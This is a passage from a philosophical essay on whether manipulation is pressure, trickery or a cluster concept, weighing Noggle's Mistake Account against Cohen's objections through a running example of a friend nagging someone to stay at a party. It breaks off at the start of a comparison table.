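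Perhaps only costs count as pressure. Dunstan says that someone who offers him £100 to paint a fence has just hired him. But to tell costs from benefits, one needs to know what would have happened otherwise, and Robert Nozick pointed out in 1969 that this could mean what normally happens or what morality requires. In his example, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with an ordinary morning, but a threat compared with what the owner owes the slave. Nozick's solution was to use whichever comparison the recipient prefers, which makes the owner's proposal a threat. Habitual sulkers raise the same problem. If Hansel sulks every time he doesn't get his way, his promise to be pleasant at the Chinese restaurant is an improvement on Gretel's usual evening. Nozick's rule would still make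 it a threat, because she would prefer the courtesy he owes her.

Even so, the difference between penalties and benefits doesn't match the difference between manipulation and ordinary dealings. Strikers threaten to make their employer worse off than usual, but few people would call an openly announced strike manipulation. Some offers do look manipulative, such as one Dunstan describes, in which a dealer will supply an addict who has no money if he agrees to sell drugs to others. Dunstan suggests that the target's vulnerability may matter here, but admits that the line is hard to draw, since a job might pay so well that someone would find it unacceptable to turn it down. Joel Rudinow requires pressure to play on a supposed weakness, and Noggle now requires the target to give in against her own better judgement. Either condition would keep most wages from counting as manipulation.

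Openness looks more promising. Greenspan thinks that one person can influence or even control another without manipulating her, by explicitly restricting her choice. Whether the restriction is fair is a separate question, which depends partly on whether the person imposing it has the authority to do so. Sulkers usually don't state their terms, as employers, shops and strikers do. The same contrast helps with one of Dunstan's cases, in which a government wants to spend less on welfare without the bad publicity of cutting it, and so requires applicants to produce documents that most poor people do not have. An open cut might have hurt the same people just as much, but it would not have been manipulation.

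But Ben states his terms as plainly as any employer when he tells Ana not to bother calling. If explicit terms ruled out manipulation, emotional blackmail would stop being manipulative whenever the blackmailer spoke clearly.

Ben's honest sadness is easier to exclude. He will be sad if Ana goes whether or not he mentions it, and since she cares about him, she may want to take that into account. Hansel sulks to get Chinese food, so he deliberately makes refusing him unpleasant. Kligman and Culver's condition about intention captures this difference and explains how honest sadness can turn into pressure, for instance if Ben mentions it every two minutes until Ana decides to stay. But the condition doesn't exclude employers or strikers, who also deliberately make choices more or less attractive to get what they want.

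A shared understanding of what people may trade and what they may withhold seems to exclude them. Employers pay for work, and nurses in a pay dispute are withholding the labour that the dispute is about. Friends do each other favours, but a friend's affection is not supposed to depend on whether someone stays another hour at a party. Greenspan says the complaint about objectionable manipulation is that it sets unfair terms of social exchange, and she compares it to price-fixing. She is explaining what is wrong with manipulation when something is wrong with it, not defining it. A pressure theorist could still borrow the idea and say that pressure is manipulative when the influencer had no right to attach that penalty to that choice.

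This move brings a moral judgement into the definition, which Wood opposes. Critics say that moralised theories of coercion are circular and get the order of explanation backwards. A pressure theorist probably has to put up with this criticism, because the amount of pressure alone can't distinguish manipulation from an ordinary incentive. A month's wages, which are an ordinary incentive, usually exert far more pressure than a sulk.

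### Changing someone's options or changing her mind

The philosopher Joseph Raz says that coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation leaves them alone and corrupts how she makes decisions or forms preferences. Claudia Mills also sees manipulation as acting on the mind. In a passage quoted in *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021), she says that a manipulator treats reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". On either view, attaching unpleasant consequences to someone's options does not count as manipulation.

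Rudinow's 1978 paper describes an awkward case for them. A man called Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him, saying he has had another terrible fight with his wife and that without a bed he will end up drunk, brawling, and in the emergency ward or in jail. The admitting officer refuses because the clinic is overburdened. Smith answers that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the officer will have to admit him. Half an hour later he comes back with policemen, who say they have talked him down and suggest keeping him overnight for observation. The clinic admits him.

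Rudinow thinks Smith unquestionably manipulated both the police and the officer. Noggle points out that he did so in different ways. Smith got the police to believe that he might kill himself, which is psychological manipulation. He had told the officer his plan in advance, so he did not have to change the officer's mind about anything. Instead, he left the officer no viable alternative to admitting him, which Noggle calls situational manipulation. If Raz is right, Smith did not manipulate the officer.

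Noggle compares psychological manipulation to a trick and situational manipulation to a trap. A trap removes options, whereas a trick leads someone to choose one option while leaving the others open. He adds that traps work best when nobody notices them.

Emotional blackmail doesn't fit either description very well. Ana can still leave the party, so in one sense Ben hasn't closed off any option. But she could previously leave and keep his friendship, and now she can't do both. Greenspan describes options that others have limited by the way they are "packaged together", which seems to fit Ben's threat. So whether he has changed Ana's options depends on how finely one describes them. Unlike a trap, his threat works only if she notices it.

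Ben's threat is also unusual because it concerns his own attitude, which matters to Ana only because of how she feels about him. A stranger who promised never to speak to her again would put no pressure on her. Greenspan suggests that manipulation through emotion often involves threatening the target with discomfort that comes from their own psychology. So Ben relies on Ana's feelings, as a trickster might, but he doesn't need to distort them.

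Noggle's example most like him may be a legislator who attaches a "wrecking amendment" to a bill, a clause so unappealing that the bill's supporters vote against the bill. They may know who added the clause and why, but they change their votes because they can no longer have the bill without it. Noggle distinguishes this from gerrymandering, in which a party redraws electoral districts and wins without changing anyone's vote. He leaves open whether tactics like the wrecking amendment belong with gerrymandering, because they change the situation, or with psychological manipulation, because they change what someone decides.

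In practice, the same pressure often changes both a person's state of mind and their options. Dunstan imagines that a passer-by declines a flyer and the worker handing them out says, "come on, just take it so I can get paid". The passer-by may feel guilty, without good reason, and see that taking the flyer is the quickest way to end the conversation. Raz's distinction helps describe how such an influence works. But if we used it to decide what counts as manipulation, it would exclude emotional blackmail, or turn mild cases of it into coercion, and neither result fits how people use the words.

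### Manipulation without pressure

The pressure account explains nagging, sulking, accurate peer pressure and emotional blackmail well, once it includes some standard for which burdens people may impose. It shows why these tactics can work on people who see exactly what is happening, and why they come closer to coercion as the threatened loss grows. It explains Iago's manipulation much less well, because he gets his way by giving Othello false reasons for jealousy and does not need to make refusal burdensome.

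An account that finds hidden pressure in such cases can't distinguish pressure from ordinary incentives if it treats any unsatisfied wish as pressure. Greenspan discusses Tom Sawyer, who pretends to enjoy whitewashing a fence until his friends pay him to let them do it. She suggests that he sets up a situation in which they will feel envy or frustrated curiosity if they don't join in, which implicitly threatens them with a bad outcome. But if an unsatisfied wish is enough for pressure, a bakery also pressures every hungry person who walks past.

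The lie about Marta shows more directly why this won't work. Ana would lose something by leaving, or thinks she would, because she would miss a friend she hasn't seen in a year. If Marta really were half an hour away and Ben said so, the thought of missing her would put just as much pressure on Ana, but he would only be giving her a good reason to stay. The water tower case is similar. A man who really meant to jump would have put the police under at least as much pressure as Smith did, without manipulating them.

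## Does pressure manipulate only when people act against their own judgement?

Robert Noggle now thinks that tricksters and nags both try to get their target to make a mistake. His 1996 theory dealt with faulty mental states such as false beliefs and excessive guilt, which open nagging need not cause. But a person can also make a mistake in what she does. Gorman's *What is the Difference Between Weakness of Will and Compulsion?* describes a student, Sam, who judges it best to study for an exam, plans to do so, and goes to a party anyway. Sam may be right about the exam, the party and how much each matters to her, but she has still acted akratically, meaning against her own judgement of what it would be best to do.

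Nobody pressured Sam, but suppose a friend had texted her every ten minutes until she went. According to Noggle, manipulative pressure always works like this, by getting people to do what they themselves think is worse.

### From pressure to mistakes

Noggle first made the case in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, and it is now a central part of what he calls the Mistake Account. The argument runs roughly as follows:

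1. If pressure makes giving in the target's best option, it is either an ordinary incentive or coercion.
2. Manipulative pressure is neither of these, so it leaves refusing as the better option.
3. A target who gives in to it therefore chooses the worse option, and does so akratically.
4. Acting akratically is a mistake, and so is having a false belief, an unfitting emotion or any other faulty mental state.
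5. Trickery and pressure therefore both work by getting the target to make a mistake.

Much depends on how Noggle defines manipulative pressure. In the definition Cohen quotes from the 2020 paper, someone applies it by creating "non-optimalizing incentives" for an action or "non-coercive disincentives" against refusing it. An incentive is "optimalizing" if it makes the action the best one available. Wages usually do this, since most employees are better off working for them than not. So Noggle can exclude employers without asking whether their terms are fair, a question a pressure theorist seems to have to answer.

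In *Manipulation: Its Nature, Mechanisms, and Moral Status* (2025), Noggle defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into someone's mental states or processes. He also says that people tend to choose a lesser good over a greater one when the lesser one is available immediately. This describes nagging rather well, because Ana gets peace and quiet as soon as she says yes, and doesn't face the consequences until the morning.

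According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle has suggested restating the theory as the claim that a manipulator interferes with how well someone tracks her reasons. His article for the debate with Cohen, in the Journal of Practical Ethics' *Forthcoming Articles & Letters* (2026), discusses the account's four main elements.

### Ana's options in numbers

To illustrate what the argument covers, suppose that going home is worth 10 to Ana, counting her sleep and her work in the morning, and that staying another hour is worth 6. The scale is arbitrary, and only the 4-point advantage of leaving matters.

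Now Ben sulks, which takes 2 off the value of leaving for Ana. Leaving is still worth 8, against 6 for staying. If she stays because of the sulk, she has chosen the worse option, as Noggle's account predicts. The sulk must have influenced her as much as a loss of more than 4 should have. Noggle describes this as responding to a disincentive out of proportion to its size. This may happen because the sulk starts as soon as she picks up her coat, while the tiredness is ten hours away.

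Suppose instead that Ben says he won't speak to Ana for a month if she leaves. He means it, and a month of his silence would make leaving worth 5 less to her. Leaving is now worth 5 and staying is worth 6. Ana works this out correctly and stays.

She has done what she judged best, so this is not akrasia. She is not in a faulty mental state either, at least if she dreads the silence exactly as much as it deserves. On the Mistake Account, then, Ben has not manipulated her. But this looks very much like emotional blackmail, which Noggle himself lists as a manipulative tactic.

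More generally, if Ben's penalty for refusing is *c*, leaving is worth 10 − *c* to Ana, which is more than 6 when *c* is below 4. So his penalties can be manipulative up to that point, but above it he has to be doing something else to her, even if his methods and motives stay the same.

### Is the month of silence coercion, or a bargain?

Noggle's definition requires manipulative pressure to be non-coercive. If a penalty becomes coercive once it makes giving in the better choice, then Ben has stopped manipulating Ana and started coercing her. One might welcome this result, since threats get worse as the penalty grows and calling Ben's behaviour coercion does not excuse it.

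I doubt that most people mean this by coercion. It would be reasonable to expect Ana to resist, since she would end up only one point worse off if she walked out. Whether Ben was coercing her would also depend on how much he was asking of her. If leaving were worth only 7 to Ana, his sulk would make staying the better choice and so would count as coercion.

Noggle's definition also allows the reply that Ben is bargaining, since it excludes incentives that make the action worthwhile. Suppose Ben offers to drive Ana to the airport on Sunday if she stays, and the lift is worth 5 to her. Staying is then worth 11, and she has good reason to accept. If the lift is worth only 2, staying is worth 8, and accepting would be a mistake. On Noggle's view, Ben would then be manipulating her if he were counting on her to be tempted anyway. That verdict seems about right for the free gift that comes with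 a magazine subscription the buyer doesn't need.

Cohen has a more troublesome case. A rich man who likes toying with people stops you in an alley and offers you a million dollars for your shoes, there and then. Cohen thinks people would normally see this as manipulative, although the offer makes handing over the shoes overwhelmingly the best thing to do. I'm less sure. The man is showing off and perhaps demeaning you, but most people would take the money and feel they had got the better of him.

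In any case, Ben's threat is not much like the lift to the airport, because he is offering Ana something she already had and could have expected to keep. Treating that as a bargain would excuse nearly every emotional blackmailer whose threats were serious enough to work.

### Has Ana made some other mistake?

A defender of the Mistake Account might reply that Ana overestimated the harm of leaving. Sulks blow over, and people who swear they won't speak to each other for a month often start again after about three days. If the harm of the silence is really 3, she should have gone home. This is surely true of many threats between friends. But if Ana believes the harm will be 5, she judges that staying is best and acts on that judgement, so she has a false belief and isn't akratic. Her case fits the broad claim that manipulation works through mistakes, but not the claim that pressure works only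 through akrasia. The reply also doesn't cover threats that are accurate.

Looking past the evening helps more. If Ana gives in, Ben learns that threatening her works. Staying beats leaving by only 1, so a small later harm could reverse the result. If there is an even chance that he will try it again and leave her worse off by 4, that reduces the expected value of staying by 2, to 4, against 5 for leaving. Parents reason like this when they refuse to buy sweets for a screaming child at the checkout. It also fits Noggle's remark about immediate goods, because the relief comes now and the harm from teaching Ben that threats work comes later. For this reason, giving in is probably often a mistake even when it looks sensible on the night.

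Giving in to pressure isn't always a mistake. Suppose Ben threatens not to speak to Ana for a month if she leaves a party early, and she is moving abroad at the end of that month. His silence would spoil their last few weeks together, and there will be no more parties at which he could repeat the threat, so she is right to stay. His threat still looks like emotional blackmail, and if anything it looks nastier because she is leaving.

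The remaining reply is that manipulation doesn't have to succeed. Noggle has defined it by the attempt since 1996, and his 2020 paper describes it as the *attempt* to get someone to make a mistake. So Ben could be manipulating Ana even if she makes no mistake, provided he was trying to cause one. For example, he might think their friendship matters less to her than it does. He expects the silence to hurt her by 2 and hopes she will panic and stay, but it actually hurts her by 5 and she stays for good reason.

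But this reply only works if Ben has misjudged Ana. If he knows that she would lose 5 from a month without him, he expects her to weigh this up and stay, so he isn't trying to get her to make a mistake. The reply also seems to assume more calculation than most blackmailers do. Ben wants company and has probably never asked himself whether Ana would be right to give in. It would be odd if whether he was manipulating her depended on the answer.

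### Cohen's objections

In his encyclopedia entry, Noggle himself says it "remains to be seen" whether the claim about akrasia will convince people, and he refers readers to Cohen's objections. Cohen has since responded to Noggle in *On Noggle's "Mistake Account"*, written for the debate that De Marco and Davies edited.

Cohen's book begins its objections with Barnhill's family camping trip, in which one parent gets the children cheering so that the other can't refuse without disappointing them. Cohen thinks this is clearly manipulation by pressure. The reluctant parent isn't tricked, since he understands exactly what his partner has done, and he isn't coerced. He doesn't seem to act against his better judgement either. Cohen calls giving in rational, even wise, given how the children would feel. He adds that similar cases, such as the month of silence, can be made up by having the manipulator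 change the circumstances until giving in becomes sensible.

In another of Cohen's cases, a beggar studies the people he approaches. He follows a family into a shop that sells expensive chocolates and asks the father for money at the till. The father often gives to charity, though he prefers organisations to individuals and wouldn't have stopped in the street. Now his hand is already in his pocket, his children are watching, and it would be embarrassing to walk out with the chocolates and give nothing. He gives, acting on values he holds. Cohen uses the case against Noggle's 1996 theory, but it applies equally to the newer one, because embarrassment is a kind of pressure and the father makes no mistake in responding to it.

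I think the beggar is a weaker case than the camping trip. Charities ask for money in December for much the same reasons, and people don't usually call that manipulation. Someone could say the beggar only picked a moment when the father was likely to notice something he already cared about. Perhaps the beggar seems manipulative because of the stalking or the use of the children.

Cohen also describes a friend who can't decide between two options. You know her well enough to see that she will end up choosing *x*, which is plainly best for her by her own standards, but she may lose the chance if she delays. So you rush and prod her until she is anxious and irritated and shouts that she'll choose *x*. You have pressured her into it, but Cohen says that she has neither made a mistake nor acted against her better judgement.

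Noggle could reply that moving people towards what they have reason to do is different from leading them astray, as he has always held. In his 1996 paper, for instance, a psychologist who conditions a patient to want what the patient already thinks best is doing therapy, not manipulation. Cohen objects that someone can bring about a good result in a manipulative way. He mentions Freud's idea that a patient in psychoanalysis transfers feelings of love for a parent onto the therapist. Cohen thinks a therapist who quietly encourages this to get at what the patient is hiding is manipulating the patient, even if the patient is better for it.

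Noggle has another possible answer in the case of the wavering friend. You made her anxious on purpose, and if her anxiety was out of proportion to the risk of losing the option, he can call that unfitting emotion a mistake even though she chose well. This answer won't cover every version of the story, and her irritation, at least, seems fitting.

Cohen also objects to Noggle's claim that a target of manipulative pressure reacts more strongly than the penalty warrants. Two incentives, Cohen replies, can be equally strong and yet differ in whether they seem manipulative. In many situations an offer of sex would seem manipulative where an equally strong offer of money would not. Similarly, withdrawing encouragement from someone might affect her as much as withdrawing her welfare payments, or even more, but people are much more likely to call the first manipulative and the second coercive.

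This seems right to me, and it matches what happened with Ben. Money and a friend's affection feel different as means of persuasion, whatever value we assign them. Noggle could accept this and say the difference is in which incentives people commonly overreact to, since people often act against their judgement for approval or sex, or for fear of losing a friend. But then the kind of incentive would only be a clue to whether someone had been manipulated, and a person who gave such an offer no more weight than it deserved would not have been, which is the point in dispute.

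Cohen's last objection goes further, because he doubts that the mistakes in Noggle's theory are mistakes at all. Someone who gave way to social pressure only after calculating that it was the better option would be hard to live with. He would also be overconfident, since other people often see things he has missed and can't explain them on the spot. Cohen thinks that a well-adjusted person is disposed to be swayed at the right moments, out of habit rather than by calculating how much energy resistance is worth. If he is right, Ana might stay because of Ben's sulk, at 6 against 8, without having done anything wrong.

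One could reply that the numbers should already include the value of getting along with people, and that staying would be worth more than 6 if they did. Cohen would presumably say that the numbers are beside the point, since nobody deciding at eleven at night whether to stay can list all the benefits of being easy to get on with. I find it hard to settle this in general. People can be too stubborn or too easily led, but knowing that doesn't tell us whether Ana was being reasonable or too easily led when she stayed.

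### Weakness of will, or a change of mind?

All this assumes that a nagged person gives in while still thinking that she should refuse. Socrates denies that this ever happens in a passage of Plato's *Protagoras* quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will*, where he says that nobody who knows or believes that another course is better will continue on his present one. If he is right, Noggle cannot appeal to akrasia. When Ana gave in, she would have come to think that staying was better. Either she would be right, and Ben would have given her a real reason, or she would be wrong, and the nagging would have worked by causing a false belief, which would make it a kind of trickery after all.

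Most philosophers now accept that people sometimes act against their judgement, but how often nagging makes them do so is less clear. Ana might take off her coat while still thinking "I should really go". Or, after the fifth request, she might come to believe that one more hour won't hurt, and only see in the morning that this was silly.

Richard Holton's view of weakness of will covers both people who give in against their own judgement and people whose judgement changes under pressure. As Gorman explains, the standard view is that weakness of will is akrasia, or acting against one's own judgement, whereas Holton thinks it is acting against one's resolutions. Holton has also argued that temptation often works by shifting people's judgement, so that when they give in they think they are doing the right thing. Suppose Ana resolved on the bus to leave by eleven, partly because she expected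 Ben to press her to stay. If she drops the resolution after a few minutes of pleading, Holton can call her weak-willed, whether or not she still believes she ought to go.

I think Noggle should borrow this. Nagging often leads people to give up a sensible resolution too easily, which is a mistake. A parent who decides that a child won't have a phone before the age of fourteen does so fully expecting to be nagged about it.

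It doesn't solve his problem with the month of silence. Ana made her resolution without knowing that Ben would threaten to cut her off, and it isn't weak to reconsider when the stakes change. Some people who give in to pressure also have no resolution to break. A passer-by who takes a flyer to get rid of the person handing it out had probably never thought about flyers.

Gorman distinguishes weakness of will from compulsion. On Gorman's account, a person acts compulsively when she acts on a desire only to get rid of it, whereas a weak-willed person gives some weight to what she desires. If Ana has gone wrong in giving in to Ben's nagging, it looks more like weakness. Her case resembles compulsion because she says yes just to make something stop, but that thing is Ben's asking, not a desire of her own. She could also readily endorse her wish for some quiet.

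### Why the sixth request works

Ana says no five times and yes the sixth time, although Ben has given her no new reason. Akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement, would explain this if each refusal made the next one harder. Michael Cholbi explains why it would by appealing to ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use.

Many experiments once seemed to support this. Typically, people who had just done something that took self-control gave up sooner on the next task. But in 2016 a team led by Martin Hagger reported an average effect close to zero in a larger experiment, with more than 2,000 participants in 23 laboratories. Kathleen Vohs and colleagues found a similarly small effect in 2021, with some 3,500 participants in 36 laboratories.

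Those laboratory studies didn't test pleading by a friend, and their short tasks may not have tired the participants much. So persistent asking could still wear people down. But a philosopher can't cite ego depletion as the reason, and Noggle's theory doesn't depend on it. He relies on the broader claim that people overvalue what they can have immediately.

Ana may also give in at the sixth request without making any mistake. Suppose each further request leaves her half a point worse off. Only the requests still to come should affect her choice, since the earlier ones are over. If Ben will ask twice more before she reaches the street, refusing leaves her 1 point worse off. Leaving is worth 9 and she should go. If Ben is her flatmate and will follow her home, she can expect ten more requests before she gets to sleep. Refusing then leaves her 5 points worse off, and she may as well stay. By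 the sixth request, she may have realised that many more are coming.

This suggests that Noggle's account fits a pushy stranger or a friend at the door better than it fits nagging between people who live together, where the target may really face hundreds of requests. But people who live together also have the most to lose by showing that nagging works. I don't know how these two considerations balance in practice, and it probably varies between households.

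### What the 1996 theory already had

Noggle's appeal to akrasia is less of a departure from his earlier work than it may seem. In one of the eight sample cases in his 1996 paper, Satan tempts Christ, who is fasting in the wilderness, by reminding him that he could turn the stones into bread. Noggle counted temptation as manipulation because it produces what he called "motivational akrasia", in which a person's strongest desire is not for what she believes she has most reason to do. He could have said the same about nagging then, since Ben's nagging tempts Ana with peace and quiet.

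Whether the new theory adds anything here depends on what akrasia is. If people always act on their strongest desire, Ana can only stay against her judgement if her desire for quiet has grown too strong. That is a faulty desire, and the 1996 theory covers it. But perhaps she can stay even when her desires are in good order and her wish to go home is still the stronger. The fault then lies in her choice and not in any state that led up to it. Noggle avoids deciding between these two views by speaking of mistakes in general.

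The more important change is in what Noggle counts as manipulation. In 1996 he set aside cases in which someone alters a person's circumstances and leaves her mind alone. An account of pressure can't reasonably do that, since penalties and rewards are part of a person's circumstances. Cohen reports that Noggle's later work also covers "nudges", which steer people by changing how options are presented, without forcing them. When a cafeteria puts salads at eye level so that more people will choose them, Noggle thinks the placement works by making an irrelevant fact more noticeable, which he regards as a form of trickery.

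Cohen answers that a customer who takes the salad in front of him isn't doing anything substandard, because searching the shelves for something slightly tastier would waste his short lunch break. Noggle can insist that the customer has made a small mistake. But by that standard an interviewer also makes one when she warms to a candidate because of a smart suit, and Noggle doesn't want to say that the candidate is clearly manipulating her. Similarly, if we count Ana's staying as a mistake, even though a month of silence would have been worse for her than the hour, we would have to say the same of almost anyone who has ever given way to keep a friend.

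## Is manipulation two kinds of influence, or a loose family?

Ben's lie about Marta fits the trickery account, and his nagging fits the pressure account. The simplest response is to combine them in a *disjunctive account*, on which an influence is manipulation if it is either trickery or pressure. This account is *pluralist* because it recognises more than one kind of manipulation and doesn't claim that they share a defining feature. Joel Rudinow proposed a theory of this form in 1978, in one of the earliest philosophical papers on the subject.

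### Rudinow's two definitions

Rudinow first said that someone attempts to manipulate a person if and only if he attempts to influence her behaviour "by means of deception or pressure or by playing on a supposed weakness". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he then decided that pressure is manipulative only when the influencer aims it at some supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. His final definition therefore covers only deception and playing upon a supposed weakness.

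Pressure that targets no weakness therefore no longer counts as manipulation. Striking nurses put heavy pressure on hospital managers, but they don't rely on a flaw in the managers' characters.

The word "supposed" means that the influencer only has to believe the target has the weakness. If Ben thinks Ana can't bear to be disliked and uses this against her, he is attempting to manipulate her even if she can bear it. The second part of the definition also covers some influence that involves neither lies nor pressure. In one of Cohen's examples, you know that a colleague will do almost anything for people who flatter her, so you flatter her at every opportunity, but only for things you really admire. You tell her nothing false, and she loses nothing by ignoring you. Rudinow can say that you are manipulating her by playing on a weakness, whereas someone who defines manipulation as deception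 or pressure has to say that you aren't.

It is hard to say what counts as a weakness. Ben's threat of a month's silence works because Ana values his friendship. If valuing a friendship is a weakness, then needing a salary presumably is too, and the revision excludes very little. If it isn't, then Ben doesn't manipulate Ana by threatening her accurately, unless he also thinks she cares too much about him. Noggle's Mistake Account had trouble with the same kind of case. Nagging is also a problem for the revision, because Ben hopes that Ana will give in but needn't think she is unable to resist, and disliking repetition is hardly a personal failing.

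Even the admitting officer in Rudinow's own water tower case doesn't clearly have a weakness. Noggle discusses "maneuvering" in a 1996 footnote on Rudinow, and being left with very limited options describes the officer better than having a weakness does. But it doesn't describe the flattered colleague, who has all the options she had before.

### What the "or" leaves out

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several philosophers who have followed Rudinow's approach, each writing about a particular practice. Thomas Tomlinson (1986) wrote about doctors' influence on their patients' choices, Shlomo Sher (2011) about how to assess immorally manipulative marketing, and Amulya Mandava and Joseph Millum (2013) about manipulation in enrolling people in research. Defining manipulation as trickery or pressure does little harm in work like this. Someone who reviews a recruitment script can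 check whether it will mislead volunteers and whether it will pressure them without a theory of why both count as manipulation.

Defining manipulation as trickery or pressure is less satisfying as an account of what manipulation is, because it doesn't explain why the two belong together. A word for influencing people by either lying or tickling would have a clear definition but no use. Noggle accepts that manipulation may come in two irreducibly different forms, but he thinks philosophers should conclude this only reluctantly, after a serious search for a common feature. The trickery, pressure and Mistake accounts are part of that search, and each has trouble with some fairly clear case. That makes pluralism more plausible, though there may be a common feature that nobody has found yet.

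A second problem is that a disjunctive account includes every case that either half wrongly includes, since an "or" can add cases to a theory but never remove any. In an example of Cohen's, a passer-by asks a man in a foul mood whether the street leads to the market. The man knows the answer but doesn't want a conversation, so he snaps "No clue!" Cohen thinks the man has lied without manipulating anyone. The man took no interest in how the passer-by's mind worked and wanted only to be left alone.

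Rudinow's definition counts this as manipulation because it treats any influence by deception as enough. Noggle's counts it too. Saying that the man manipulated the passer-by does sound odd, but perhaps only because "lied to him" is the more exact complaint. If Cohen is right, the deception half of Rudinow's definition needs narrowing, as Rudinow narrowed the pressure half.

### Three reasons for putting them together

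A pluralist could reply that trickery and pressure belong together because neither is rational persuasion. But coercion isn't rational persuasion either, and nor is an innocent influence such as wearing a smart suit to an interview. For the reply to work, the pluralist would have to find a feature that persuasion shares with other innocent kinds of influence, but that trickery and pressure both lack.

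Moti Gorin's definition, which Cohen discusses at length, is the most careful attempt at this. Gorin's central idea is that a manipulator deliberately fails to track reasons. He lists four ways of doing this, any one of which is enough if the influence is deliberate and non-coercive:

1. The influencer believes that the target lacks sufficient reason to do what he wants.
2. He believes that she has sufficient reason, but it isn't what motivates him.
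3. Her reason does motivate him, but he leads her to act for a different one.
4. He uses a method that doesn't reliably track reasons, such as playing background music that he knows will affect her.

Gorin's definition also has several "ors", but one idea connects them. Ben's lie about Marta comes under the first item if he thinks Ana would do better to go home. His threat of silence gives her a real reason to stay, but he is moved by wanting company and not by her reasons, so it seems to belong under the second. But an employer who offers extra pay for Saturday work usually isn't moved by the worker's need for money either, so on a literal reading he would be a manipulator too.

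Some manipulators also seem to use nothing but persuasion. In one of Gorin's cases, James will inherit money when his cousin Jacques dies. Jacques believes in God and thinks he would have no reason to go on living if there were no God. James presents him with the best arguments for atheism, and Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. Jacques's reasoning works as it should throughout. In a milder case of Cohen's, Gabby has no preference between options A and D. Daphne, who would profit from D, steers her there by giving her decent reasons to choose B, later to move to C, and finally to move to D. If these cases are manipulation, a contrast with persuasion can't be what all manipulation has in common.

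The pluralist could also appeal to consent. Medical ethicists widely believe that manipulation undermines consent, whether a doctor manipulates a patient by misleading him or by pressing him. Al and colleagues (2023) argued that researchers could ethically use some well-known manipulative techniques, such as how they frame benefits and losses, to recruit people for trials, at least if those people weren't vulnerable. Merz (2023), in *A response to Al et al. Trials 2023;24:233*, called this an affront to voluntariness. Such a complaint could apply equally to a recruiter who words things slyly and to one who won't take no for an answer.

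This reply would be well supported if lies and pressure spoiled consent in the same way when the stakes were the same, but it isn't clear that they do. Suppose Ben wants to borrow Ana's car. If he says he is visiting his mother but plans to enter the car in a demolition derby, he doesn't have her permission to use it for that. If he nags her until she hands over the keys, he has behaved badly, but he does have permission to drive the car. A pluralist might answer that consent comes in degrees, and that Ana's is weak in the second case. Perhaps Ben ought to bring the car straight back if she rings an hour later to say she has changed her mind. But coercion undermines consent too, and more thoroughly, so an effect on consent couldn't by itself distinguish manipulation from coercion. Cohen also thinks that manipulation sometimes leaves consent intact. He says people would regard the sale as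 valid even in his case of the manipulative million-dollar offer for a stranger's shoes.

A third possibility is that ordinary language groups two different kinds of influence under one word. People call two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, "jade" because they look alike, and nobody needs a theory of what they have in common underneath. "Manipulation" comes from the Latin for "hand", and according to the *Oxford English Dictionary*, its first use in English came a century before its first use for influence on people's minds. English speakers could have extended the idea of handling to both fooling people and wearing them down, even if the two work in different ways.

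One piece of evidence that "manipulation" has separate senses for trickery and pressure would be other languages with unrelated words for the two. Another is how English sentences sound. "She manipulated the joystick and her brother" is a joke because it uses the word in two senses at once. "She manipulated her father with lies and her brother with sulks" sounds normal, which suggests that speakers have one sense in mind. This doesn't rule out the comparison with jade, since people also call two stones jade when one is jadeite and the other nephrite. But jadeite and nephrite look similar, so a pluralist who relies on the comparison should be able to explain how a lie resembles a sulk.

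### Mixtures

Another approach treats trickery and pressure as ingredients that one act can combine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a space with two dimensions, one running from rational persuasion to coercion and the other from rational persuasion to outright lying. If rational persuasion is at (0, 0), coercion at (1, 0) and outright lying at (0, 1), nagging might be at (0.3, 0). Ben's warning that everyone will tease Ana might be at (0.4, 0.4) if he exaggerates, since he is then both pressing and misleading her. Manipulation would be the region between the three corners.

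Sapir Handelman suggested something like this in 2009. He also added a third dimension for how much control the influencer has, and he may need it. Without it, an outright lie is at a corner, just as coercion is. That may suit the man at the crossing, and Handelman does say that a liar "simply misleads the target" and lacks a manipulator's sophistication. But the lie about Marta is at the same corner, and most people would call that manipulation. Sincere flattery is at (0, 0), along with honest argument. Adding control might separate these cases, but whether it does depends largely on what control is.

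Handelman has also called manipulation a "weird mixture" of persuasion, coercion and deception. Cohen replies that this doesn't explain which mixtures count as manipulation, or whether one of the ingredients can be missing. He also finds it hard to see how such different things could mix, since persuasion provides information and deception hides it.

Patricia Greenspan's view is similar but stricter if taken as a definition. She writes that cases of manipulation "seem to have a foot in both" coercion and deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a "conjunctive" theory because it would require both. The obvious counterexamples are cases that involve only one, such as Ben's open nagging and Iago's hints.

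Greenspan's remark is much more convincing as a description of what usually happens. People who sulk often exaggerate how hurt they are, and people who lie to their friends often choose lies that would be embarrassing to question.

### Manipulation as a family

Philosophers who think that manipulation has no definition can allow for all of these cases. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that the word "manipulative" has what she called "combinatorial vagueness". There is no exact combination of features that an influence must have to be manipulative, just as there is no exact number of hairs at which someone stops being bald. Her list of features includes deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, unethicalness, inhibiting rational deliberation and playing on non-rational impulses. She holds that no single feature on the list is necessary or sufficient.

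On a disjunctive account like Rudinow's, deception alone is enough for manipulation. For Ackerman, a lie with no other feature on the list needn't be manipulation, and the same is true of pressure alone.

Cohen's theory is a more detailed version of the same idea. He treats manipulation as a *cluster concept*, which people apply to a case according to how closely it resembles the clear examples. *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* (2025) explains this resemblance by a conceptual metaphor. Such a metaphor is a way of understanding one thing in terms of another, as when people talk about spending, saving and wasting time as if it were money. Cohen argues that people see some influence through the metaphor of "mechanification", in which one person operates another like a machine. As an influence gradually changes, it reaches a threshold at which people begin to see it as manipulation, and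 Cohen thinks that this perception constitutes the concept.

He lists ten features that contribute to it, and says that the more of them a case has, the closer it is to the typical examples. Cohen's summary of the list is brief, so the descriptions in this table expand on it a little. The table applies the list to the "No clue!" at the crossing, the lie about Marta, and an open guilt trip in which Ben reminds Ana of the weekend he spent helping her move and makes no secret of why.

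| Feature | Open guilt trip | "No clue!" | Lie about Marta |
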